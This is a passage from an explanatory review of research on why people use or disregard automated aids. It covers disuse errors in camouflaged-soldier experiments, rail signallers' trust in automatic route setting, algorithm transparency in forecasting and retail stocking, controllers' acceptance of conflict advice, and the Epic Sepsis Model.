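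Other psychologists have treated disuse mainly as an error. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, divided these errors into three kinds. In a recognition error, operators don't realise that they can choose between the aid and another method. In an appraisal error, they know about both but misjudge how useful one of them is. In an action error, they know which option has the better expected outcome and deliberately take the other.

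In the experiments behind this work, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs had a soldier in them. Participants said whether they had seen one and how confident they were before seeing the result from a computerised "contrast detector".

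At the end, the experimenters told some participants how many mistakes they and the detector had made. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten random photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, the detector made half as many mistakes as the participant, and 67 per cent still chose their own answers.

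The effort of engaging the detector can't explain these choices, because it had already produced its answers and participants had nothing to set up, check or correct. Participants also didn't make recognition errors, since the experimenters had presented both options to them.

Some of them may have made appraisal errors. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the detector less than themselves. Anyone who said this after learning that the detector was far more accurate was still underrating it. A follow-up experiment supports this explanation, because participants were less likely to reject the detector if they received feedback on its superior performance after each photograph, at the end, or both.

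Others gave reasons that had nothing to do with accuracy. One participant preferred to earn coupons through their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me". About 17 per cent of participants with an automated aid gave reasons of this kind, as did 44 per cent of those whose aid was another person. By Beck and colleagues' definition, a participant who knows that the detector would earn more and turns it down has made an action error. But the participant may care about something besides coupons, and turning down the detector cost little. If a participant was right 80 per cent of the time and the detector 90 per cent, choosing the detector would earn an average of one more correct answer in ten, worth 50 cents.

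It is also not a mistake for people to rely on their own judgment when they and the detector are equally accurate. Of the participants who learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent correctly explained that relying on the detector wouldn't earn them more.

Dzindolet and colleagues found the opposite problem when participants saw the detector's verdict before giving their own. Participants misjudged 27 per cent of the photographs that the detector got wrong, but 13 per cent of those it got right. The researchers concluded that people were more likely to accept the detector's wrong answers than to reject its correct ones. This held whether the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. They attributed the difference between the experiments to the order of the answers, since someone who sees the machine's verdict first may not look as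 hard. That may be right, but the experiments also measured different things. One recorded separate judgements about 200 photographs, while the other recorded a single bet on ten of them.

Dzindolet and colleagues expected larger rewards to reduce disuse in experiments like theirs, but they also suggested that people with a lot at stake try harder themselves and may therefore neglect the aid. They cited interviews with soldiers who had turned off their automated systems during the Gulf War. In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) offered students zero, three or six credit points for correct simulated firing decisions. Some of the students had advice from a machine that never made a mistake. The number of points made no significant difference. This doesn't settle whether higher stakes would make people choose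 better, because the stakes in combat are much higher than course credit.

### Free choice after training

In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants in an experiment tracked ships by collecting evidence about their movement, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Afterwards they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

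Once participants were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. Yet they performed better than they had on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues took this as a sign that briefly practicing good habits can improve people's later decisions, even if they don't keep up all of them.

The drop in use could be mild, mistaken disuse, or it could be a sensible way to save effort if participants had learned which cases they could manage alone. To tell which, researchers would need to know how well the same people would have done by following the trained routine throughout, and how much time and effort that would have taken. Participants also cut back on evidence and on the aid at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how either change affected their performance.

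### Separating sensible disuse from mistakes

The most direct test would measure the same operator with and without the aid, time how long the aid takes to set up and check, calculate the best policy, and compare it with what the operator does. Part of this is already possible for accuracy. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) compared people who used an aid to detect signals with an ideal user who combined the aid's information with their own perfectly. People were close to ideal when the aid was little better than chance, but fell far short when it was reliable. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that they were wasting good advice, because even badly used advice can raise accuracy.

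Researchers could also change only the time it takes to engage the autopilot. If participants in Kirlik's simulation could engage it in half a second, those who flew somewhat better than it did should start switching it on when they had to type. If they did, the long engagement time was probably why they had left it off. If they still left it off, habit or misjudgement would be a better explanation. Kirlik varied the engagement time in his calculations but didn't run this experiment.

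Giving operators accurate feedback on an aid can test whether they misjudge it. If they then use it more, they had probably underrated it. If their use doesn't change, they may be avoiding a burden that the feedback doesn't cover, or they may care about something other than the result.

In a real workplace, researchers would also need to know when people stop using the aid. An operator who drops it only during rushes may be saving scarce attention, but that wouldn't explain why someone also ignores it on quiet days, when checking would be easy. Low trust is one possible explanation, but it may be justified, so a survey showing that operators distrust an aid doesn't show that they ought to use it.

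### What the model leaves out

Kirlik's model counts points in a game, so it leaves out blame. An operator may expect more criticism for following a machine's bad advice than for making an ordinary mistake. The aid in the earlier example takes 33 seconds on average. If the operator would accept 40 seconds of extra work to avoid being blamed for one of its mistakes, its effective average time rises to 10 + 15 + 0.2 × 80 = 41 seconds, and doing the job by hand becomes the better choice. Blame could also lead people to use an aid, if managers punish those who ignore it. Dzindolet and colleagues expected some people to feel less responsible for a result they share with a machine, and so to put in less effort.

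Kirlik's model also leaves out pride in skill. The participants who wanted to earn their own coupons were students doing a task they had just learned. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming good at a job could feel much more strongly about handing part of it over. They may also have a practical reason to refuse, since people can lose a skill they stop practising, and they may need it when the aid fails.

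The model's six parameters are also fixed, whereas people get faster with practice. Suppose a beginner using the aid takes 45 seconds to do the 40-second job on each of the first twenty attempts, and 33 seconds after that. The first twenty attempts lose 100 seconds in total, which takes fifteen more to recover. An operator who compares the two methods on the first day will reject an aid that would have saved time overall by the thirty-fifth use.

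Experience can also make people pay less attention to an aid. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who becomes less likely to follow advice each time it repeats what they already knew, and more likely after it saves them from a mistake. In their main example, each redundant piece of advice cuts the chance of following the next one by 30 per cent, so a user who starts by following everything has about a 34 per cent chance of following the next piece of advice after three redundant ones in a row.

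The simulated user was always right in familiar situations but only 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice was always correct. The user made 65.1 per cent of decisions correctly without advice and 83.6 per cent with advice always on. Accuracy rose to 86.6 per cent when the system withheld advice in situations the user could handle alone. Steyvers and Mayer built the loss of attention into their model as an assumption and have not yet tested it on people.

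## Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Many British rail signallers work with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), software that directs trains by itself. Participants in Kirlik's simulation could either fly by hand or leave the flying to the autopilot, but signallers can also leave ARS running while they overrule it for one train or one stretch of track.

A signaller decides which trains may move, where they go and in what order. Railways divide their track into sections, and normally only one train may occupy a section at a time. To send a train forward, the signaller sets a route, which moves the points (the movable rails at a junction) and changes the signals. Separate equipment, called interlocking, prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, so many of their hardest decisions are about delay. If a late express and a punctual stopping train approach the same junction, the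 signaller must choose which one waits.

Automatic route setting (ARS) reads the timetable, sets routes for trains as they arrive, and works out which train should go first when some are late. In normal conditions it can run every train in the timetable. It goes further than the decision aids described so far, because it acts unless the signaller stops it. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

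A signaller who wants the stopping train to go first can set its route by hand before ARS routes the express through the junction. They can also disable ARS over that part of the track, or put an electronic reminder on a signal to block any route through it. They rarely switch ARS off altogether, except during extreme disruption. ARS operates unless the signaller intervenes, so the effort lies in overriding it, whereas Kirlik's autopilot took effort to engage.

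### How much work ARS saves

In a simulator experiment reported in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared automatic route setting (ARS) with two simpler methods. Six experienced signallers from a large London signal box each handled the same half-hour of traffic three times, once setting every route by hand, once using a tool that sends trains along preset paths, and once using ARS. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

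| Method | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after it | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Preset paths | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply with ARS, because signallers who had mostly been watching suddenly had to block off the platform and steer trains around it. Even so, their workload was still lower than with either of the other methods. ARS helped less when the job became harder, but it never became clumsy automation in Wiener's sense. The difference in score between ARS and the preset paths could have been due to chance.

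Earlier, less favourable research with signallers suggested that ARS didn't reduce workload during disruption, and that it might add mental work because signallers had to anticipate what it would do. The simulator study may have understated this problem. The experimenters deliberately chose a disruption that needed few phone calls and little use of the rule book, and real disruptions often need a lot of both.

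### Watching signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied why some signallers overrule automatic route setting (ARS) more than others. They picked one signalling centre where signallers reportedly used ARS little, one where they used it a lot, and two where use varied. They observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in these four centres, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6 in the afternoon. There were 24 observations because three of the men happened to be on duty twice.

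Every five seconds, an observer noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", such as reading a newspaper. Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. These covered its reliability, competence and feedback, and how well it coped with varied circumstances. They also covered whether signallers could depend on it, predict it and understand it, whether they liked using it, and their faith in it in situations they had no reason to think it could handle. The last statement was "I trust ARS".

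On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening, but intervention ranged from 1 to 19 per cent. Signallers chose not to use automatic route setting (ARS) in only one of the 24 observations.

Because traffic differed between workstations, the researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high intervention groups. They left out repeat observations and two observations with significant disruption. Of the remaining 19 signallers, eight were in the low group and five in the high group. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to say that it gave explicit information about what it was going to do. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how competent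 they thought ARS was. The time signallers spent monitoring was unrelated to any of their answers.

Laboratory studies had mostly found that trust depended mainly on reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical systems, which have to be reliable anyway.

### Does understanding matter most?

The conclusion applies to differences between signallers, not necessarily to why they use ARS at all. Every signaller agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions. This shared opinion can't explain why some intervene more than others, but it may well be the main reason they all leave the system on. If ARS regularly sent trains the wrong way, signallers who understood it well would presumably be the first to switch it off.

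The samples are also too small to rank the influences. With 19 statements and three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), there were 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine looked significant, which is more than chance would suggest, although answers to similar questions tend to be correlated. But the gap between the groups was only slightly clearer for understanding than for reliability, and a few more signallers could have reversed the order.

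Using ARS may also lead signallers to understand it. A signaller who leaves it alone sees more of what it does and has more chances to learn how it behaves. Nobody tested how well the signallers understood ARS, so some may only have thought they did. One signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days when everything was running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, which a settled opinion of ARS can't explain.

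Balfe and colleagues counted interventions as disuse, but they couldn't tell from their observations why a signaller had intervened. Some interventions may have prevented a delay that automatic route setting would have caused.

### What trust rests on

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust in people and machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They trace trust in automation to three kinds of information: performance (what it does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For a signaller, performance includes how often ARS has kept trains on time, and process includes its rules for choosing between late trains. Its purpose is to run a timetable, so signallers have a reason to be wary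 of it when a blocked line has made the timetable useless.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add that trust should change by the right amount as the automation's capability changes, and should be specific to each function and situation. The signallers did distinguish between situations, agreeing that ARS works well in normal conditions and strongly disagreeing that it does under disruption.

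The signallers had good reason to distrust ARS. Its algorithms can't allow for every circumstance, or for timetable changes made after they were written, so signallers can't rely on it to make the right decision during disruption. Training that persuaded them to trust it more at those times would make their trust less accurate.

In Lee and See's account, knowing how a system works can be a reason to trust it, but trust also lets people rely on systems too complex for them to understand fully. A signaller who can't see why ARS is holding a train may leave the system alone because it is usually right.

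Better explanations might therefore raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. This doesn't show that explanations improve the calibration of trust, because a plausible explanation for a bad decision could raise trust when it ought to fall.

### Trust and self-confidence

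In experiments by Muir, Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control equipment by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same pattern in a warehouse-management task. Making the task harder didn't increase participants' use of the automation, but it didn't lower their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third, use depended on how demanding participants felt the task was.

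Patton describes a 1995 study by Riley in which people's confidence in their own ability influenced how much they used automation. That confidence was a poor guide to their skill, and their actual accuracy without the automation was unrelated to how much they used it.

Most of the signallers thought automatic route setting was less competent than they were. If they had decided only by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, they would have switched it off. They may have left it on because it saved them from setting dozens of easy routes by hand, even if they were sure they could handle a difficult junction better.

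The signallers also don't fit a simple version of algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015, after five experiments in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the algorithm forecast, and seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

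After at least five years with ARS, the signallers had presumably seen it make many mistakes, and nearly all of them still used it. One reason may be that they could correct it. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The camouflaged-soldier experiments also showed that feedback on an aid doesn't always discourage people from using it.

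### Stated trust and actual use

People who report more trust in automation tend to use it only slightly more. Patton collected studies that had measured both and found an average correlation of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust therefore account for about two per cent of the differences in use.

Even the plant experiments offer little support for a simple link. Patton's table lists three correlations for Lee and Moray's 18 participants, all slightly negative. It also lists two for Muir and Moray, −0.16 and 0.71, each based on six participants. With six people, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance test, so the higher figure could be due to chance.

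Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. In a separate analysis of experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A survey taken after an upgrade could therefore show a large rise in trust even if operators' behaviour changed much less.

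Trust was somewhat better at predicting how closely people watched the automation. In the studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Balfe and colleagues expected the same pattern among signallers but did not find it. They judged monitoring partly by whether a signaller was sitting up or leaning back, which is a cruder measure than eye tracking.

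Correlations across people can also hide a link within each person. Two operators who trust an aid equally may rate their trust differently, yet both may use the aid less on days when they trust it less. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* suggests another reason for weak results. It proposes that trust explains how reliability affects use only if the operator has an obvious choice and relying on the automation carries some risk. Both conditions apply to signallers, since they can overrule ARS at any moment and a bad decision can delay trains. This may be why trust and use were related in their case.

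### What trust adds to engagement cost

Lee and See accept that trust alone doesn't determine use. Operators may trust an aid and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Lee and See cite Kirlik for the second case. The explanations based on trust and effort are compatible if trust is partly the operator's estimate of how often the aid will be wrong.

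In the earlier example of a 40-second job, the aid was worth using if fewer than 37.5 per cent of its answers were wrong. An operator who expects five per cent to be wrong will use it, and so will one who expects 30 per cent, although they trust it very differently. A third who expects 40 per cent will reject it, despite trusting it almost as much as the second. Whether two operators make the same choice may therefore depend less on how much their trust differs than on whether their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

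The threshold for using an aid depends on the operator's skill. Suppose the aid takes 25 seconds to set up and check, and one answer in five is wrong. An expert who can do the job by hand, or correct a wrong answer, in 30 seconds would average 25 + 6 = 31 seconds with the aid, and so should work by hand. A slower operator who needs 40 seconds for either task would average 25 + 8 = 33 seconds with the aid, and so should use it.

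Trust can also change when the aid and the demands it places on operators stay the same. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. A model of those demands based on the true false-alarm rate would not have predicted the gossip's effect.

In a signalling centre, the two explanations are hard to separate. If automatic route setting (ARS) displayed the route it would set next, signallers would spend less effort anticipating it and would also understand it better, so a fall in interventions would fit either explanation.

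Researchers could learn more by changing only the effort of intervening. In a simulator, they could make ARS slower to restrain without changing how it chooses routes. If signallers then intervened less but reported the same trust, the added effort would be the likely reason.

Signallers' response to a single conspicuous mistake would provide another test. Suppose ARS holds up an express at one junction, but its overall error rate and the work of using it stay the same. Workload alone then gives signallers no reason to change what they do, so if they overrule ARS more often for the next few weeks, even when traffic is light, they have probably lost trust in it. If they do so only at that junction, they have lost trust in how ARS handles it but still rely on the system elsewhere.

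## Experiments on complicated algorithms and the use of advice

Signallers who said they understood automatic route setting overruled it less, so operators may resist automation that they can't understand. If understanding alone explained this, people would use a simple method more than a complicated one even when both gave the same answers and took the same effort to use. That comparison is rarely possible in workplaces, because a more complicated aid usually gives different advice and also requires different work from its users. In an experiment, researchers can keep the advice and the steps the same and change only what people know about the calculation.

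### The same forecasts with different explanations

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment with 509 online workers. Each participant saw charts of past demand for ten products and predicted demand for the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecast for each product and could revise their own. They earned 50 cents, plus up to ten cents per product for accuracy.

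The researchers told one group only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. They told a second group that the algorithm averaged demand over the last ten periods, and showed them the formula. They told a third group that the forecasts came from a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and gave them the calculations needed to reproduce them. The two methods produced identical forecasts for all ten products, so every participant received the same advice. Demand varied randomly around a fixed level, which made the average the best available forecast.

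The outcome measure was "weight on advice", which is how far a participant moves from their own forecast towards the algorithm's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first forecasts 400, sees advice of 500 and settles on 450 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

| What participants knew | Weight on advice | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Average error in final forecast |
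|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm made the forecast | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 units |
| It took an average | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 units |
| It was a neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 units |

Explaining the average reduced the weight participants gave to advice by 13 percentage points (about half a standard deviation), while explaining the neural network raised it by six points (about a quarter of a standard deviation). Participants who knew about the average also made larger errors. Copying the algorithm every time would have reduced the average error to 66 units, so all three groups would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

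Haubitz and colleagues think that people expect algorithms to be sophisticated and are disappointed by a simple one. They asked the two groups that had received explanations whether the algorithm was too simple or too complex for the task. Participants put about 15 points less weight on the advice for each step towards "too simple" on the seven-point scale, while finding the algorithm too complex made no significant difference. But participants gave these ratings after making their final forecasts, so some who had ignored the average may have justified this by calling it too simple.

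Participants who thought they saw a rising trend in a chart may also have objected that an average ignores trends, whereas a neural network might account for them. They would have been wrong about these charts, but it's a sensible objection to averaging in general.

Other experiments by the same group also found that explaining a simple method can make people less likely to follow its advice. In a class of 450 students, about 95 per cent said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that picked the parts with the most value for their weight. Those who received an explanation followed the advice less often, although it was optimal. *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues) had found the same with a simple forecasting algorithm. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann,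 Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the 2021 paper, reports experiments with identical advice and again attributes the effect to whether people think the algorithm's complexity suits the task.

### Recommendations for stocking shops

The forecasters were online workers with little at stake. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article published by MIT's business school.

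For half the decisions, employees received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays. Employees could understand how the first model worked but not the second. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they were more likely to accept the machine-learning model's recommendations. Brown doesn't say how large the difference was.

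The researchers interviewed 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple model recommended a surprising quantity, employees tried to work out why and often came up with a story that justified overruling it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees had no comparable way to dispute the machine-learning model's recommendations. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

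But the models differed in more than complexity. The simple model ignored holidays, so an employee who knew one was coming had a reason to change its recommendation. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers attribute its acceptance to both this and its opacity. Employees might be less willing to accept an equally opaque model bought from a supplier.

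Participants in the online experiment received identical advice and had no colleagues to vouch for it, so neither of these complications applied. The results make it more plausible that complexity contributed to the difference at Tapestry, though they can't show how much.

### Controllers who received their own solutions

Operators may also reject an aid because it solves a problem differently from how they would. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes experiments on this that Westin did with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn. Strategic conformance is how closely an aid's apparent way of solving a problem matches the operator's own.

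In the first experiment, 16 air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, worked through two-minute simulations. Each contained one planned conflict, in which two aircraft would come too close unless the controller changed the speed or direction of at least one. The researchers used four basic conflicts and showed each four times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that controllers wouldn't recognise it.

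The researchers spent two weeks turning the controllers' solutions into recorded advice. The controllers then came back to handle the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated aid, though no algorithm was involved. Half the suggestions each controller received were their own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different solutions to the same conflicts. The controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work.

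With an ordinary aid, it is hard to tell whether a controller rejected advice because it was poor or because it took an unfamiliar approach. In Westin's experiment, every suggestion came from one of the participating controllers and would have resolved the conflict. The same instruction, such as turning the second aircraft right, could be one controller's own solution and unfamiliar to another. The display and the supposed source of the advice were the same in both cases. If controllers still preferred their own solutions, the likely reason was that the other suggestions did not match their strategy.

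They accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for a colleague's.

The design doesn't completely separate strategy from quality, because some solutions were more popular than others. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers turn an aircraft right, the other four slow it down, and turning right is the better solution. The better solution would then be the controller's own in 12 cases and a colleague's in only four. Controllers' own solutions would be better on average, so some of the 18-point gap would come from quality. Westin acknowledges that the layout of the conflicts may have favoured certain solutions. Researchers could check for this by comparing, for each solution, how often it was accepted by controllers who had originally chosen it and by those who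 hadn't.

### Why they refused a quarter of their own solutions

Controllers rejected 25% of the suggestions that repeated their own solutions (64 of 256). A mismatch with their usual strategy can't easily explain these rejections. The percentage is safer to rely on than the count, because sixteen controllers with eight such suggestions each would make only 128, and Westin doesn't explain the difference.

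The instructions may account for some of them. The researchers told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for one they preferred.

Controllers may also have been prejudiced against machines. To test this, Westin and his colleagues ran a second experiment with five experienced controllers in Sweden, who received some advice supposedly from a computer and some supposedly from another controller. In questionnaires the controllers preferred the human adviser, but their behaviour in the simulation showed no such preference. A technical fault left the researchers with simulation data from only four controllers for most of the analysis, so they could easily have missed a moderate bias.

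A better-supported explanation is that controllers don't solve the same problem the same way each time. Westin compared how controllers solved repeated conflicts unaided across his experiments. They were consistent in their broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not in details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right and by how many degrees. A suggestion that repeated a controller's solution from three weeks earlier could therefore differ from what the same controller would have done that day.

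An aid that learns an operator's habits may therefore work better if it copies the operator's broad strategy rather than their exact choices. Even the strategy can change with the equipment. In a third experiment, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a display, one of which showed more about how the conflicting aircraft were related. They understood that version better, and with it they more often resolved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. Solutions recorded with the old display may no longer have matched how they worked with the new one. The trainees still accepted their own solutions slightly more often than other people's.

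### Complicated to calculate or complicated to use

Participants in the forecasting experiment looked at a number and typed in a final forecast, whether the advice came from an average or a neural network. The network was much more complex internally but no more complex to operate, apart from a longer explanation at the start. With the work and the accuracy held constant, participants used the more complicated algorithm more.

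None of these experiments made an aid harder to operate while keeping its advice the same, so the claim that extra steps and settings discourage people from using an aid still rests mainly on Kirlik's calculations and on cases such as time-based metering. A direct test would compare four versions of an aid that all gave the same advice. Each version would use either a simple or a complicated calculation and would require either a single click or several settings. If operating complexity discourages use, people should use the versions with several settings less, whether the calculation is simple or complicated.

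Westin's first experiment offers some indirect evidence. Controllers could accept a suggestion with one click, which also sent the instruction to the aircraft, but if they rejected it they had to resolve the conflict themselves. They accepted 74.6 per cent of suggestions in busy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Metering, by contrast, added to controllers' work at busy times.

But the busy and quiet simulations contained different conflicts, so traffic may not explain the whole difference. Westin also suspects that controllers under time pressure didn't fully assess the advice. If so, some of the extra acceptance was a step towards misuse, even though all the suggestions happened to be safe.

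He and his colleagues also varied whether a suggestion lapsed or took effect automatically if the controller didn't respond within 15 seconds. This made no detectable difference to the results, probably because controllers usually answered within about six seconds and so seldom reached the deadline.

A complicated calculation can still add work if the operator has to check it, which might discourage people from using the aid. At Tapestry, complexity seems to have had the opposite effect. Employees accepted a model they didn't understand more readily than one they did, which they spent effort questioning. A calculation too complicated to check can therefore make an aid quicker to use, as long as the calculation is right.

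The extra trust people place in a complicated method may be undeserved. Haubitz and colleagues used only algorithms that gave the best possible advice for the task, so moving closer to the neural network's forecast could only help on average. The same deference to a faulty network would have made the forecasts worse, and the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have noticed the fault.

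The findings are also hard to reconcile with the study of signallers. Among the forecasters, the group that reported the best understanding used the advice least. One possible reason is that signallers who understand automatic route setting don't have to guess what it will do next, whereas forecasters already have the answer on the screen. The content of the explanation may matter too, since a signaller may learn that there was a good reason for an odd decision, while a forecaster learns only that the computer took an average.

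### From following advice to adopting a tool

The forecasting experiment took participants about ten minutes. They had no established method to return to and didn't have to decide whether to use the algorithm again the next day. They were also unusually attentive, because the experiment excluded anyone who got a comprehension question wrong, which was more than half of those who attempted the questions. Busy employees might not read an explanation of a neural network so carefully.

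Participants learned how accurate their forecasts were only at the end. Demand varied so much that even the best forecast would have been off by roughly a quarter on average. People who saw each error as it happened might have lost trust in the algorithm, as people did in research on algorithm aversion, and a favourable first impression of its sophistication might not have lasted.

Professionals may also respond differently from online volunteers. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Online experiments may therefore overstate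 how much weight an experienced operator would give an aid. Their finding about complexity may still hold, since the employees at Tapestry made these decisions for a living and also favoured the more complicated model.

Giving advice more weight is not always an improvement either. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025) proposes that people tend to give an algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager might always move halfway from her own forecast to the computer's. That 50 per cent weight would probably be too low on an ordinary day, and too high on a day when roadworks have closed the street outside and the computer's forecast doesn't account for them.

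An average across many decisions can also hide different habits. Someone who moves halfway towards every forecast gets the same average as someone who copies half of them and ignores the rest. The second person may have worked out when the algorithm is useful, or may have stopped looking at it halfway through.

Haubitz and colleagues began their research after building a tool to help an equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company showed planners how the tool worked because it expected this to make them follow the recommendations more closely. Planners in over 80 national branches now use the tool and say they appreciate the transparency, but the researchers don't know whether it has made them follow the recommendations more often.

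## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The forecasters and stock planners received advice on decisions they already had to make. A hospital alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else to warn that a patient might be in danger. Staff responded very differently to two well-known sepsis alerts, both built with machine learning. Staff at one health system acknowledged 13 per cent of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, while clinicians at five hospitals responded to 89 per cent of those from TREWS.

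### Sepsis and the simple scores

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as a fever or a racing heart, have many other causes.

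Clinicians already had simple scores for sepsis. The SIRS criteria cover temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count, and a patient meets them if at least two are abnormal. Quick SOFA uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so a nurse can work it out at the bedside.

Hospitals can also program such rules into their electronic records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a community hospital whose records system raised an alert when a patient met two SIRS criteria and showed a sign of organ damage. Clinicians found the alert irritating, and it kept telling one doctor to reorder a blood test after the doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. At other hospitals that used similar rules, fewer than 20 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. Because the older, simpler method was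 also a nuisance, a replacement had a better chance of being adopted than metering had against miles-in-trail.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model used a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score was the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Each hospital decided which score would trigger an alert, who should respond and how. Michigan set its threshold at 6 on its wards, where alerts appeared in the records nurses were using.

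In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records of 38,455 past hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, reports that the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Of the roughly 6,900 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, or 12 per cent. The study measured accuracy, not how clinicians responded or whether patients did better.

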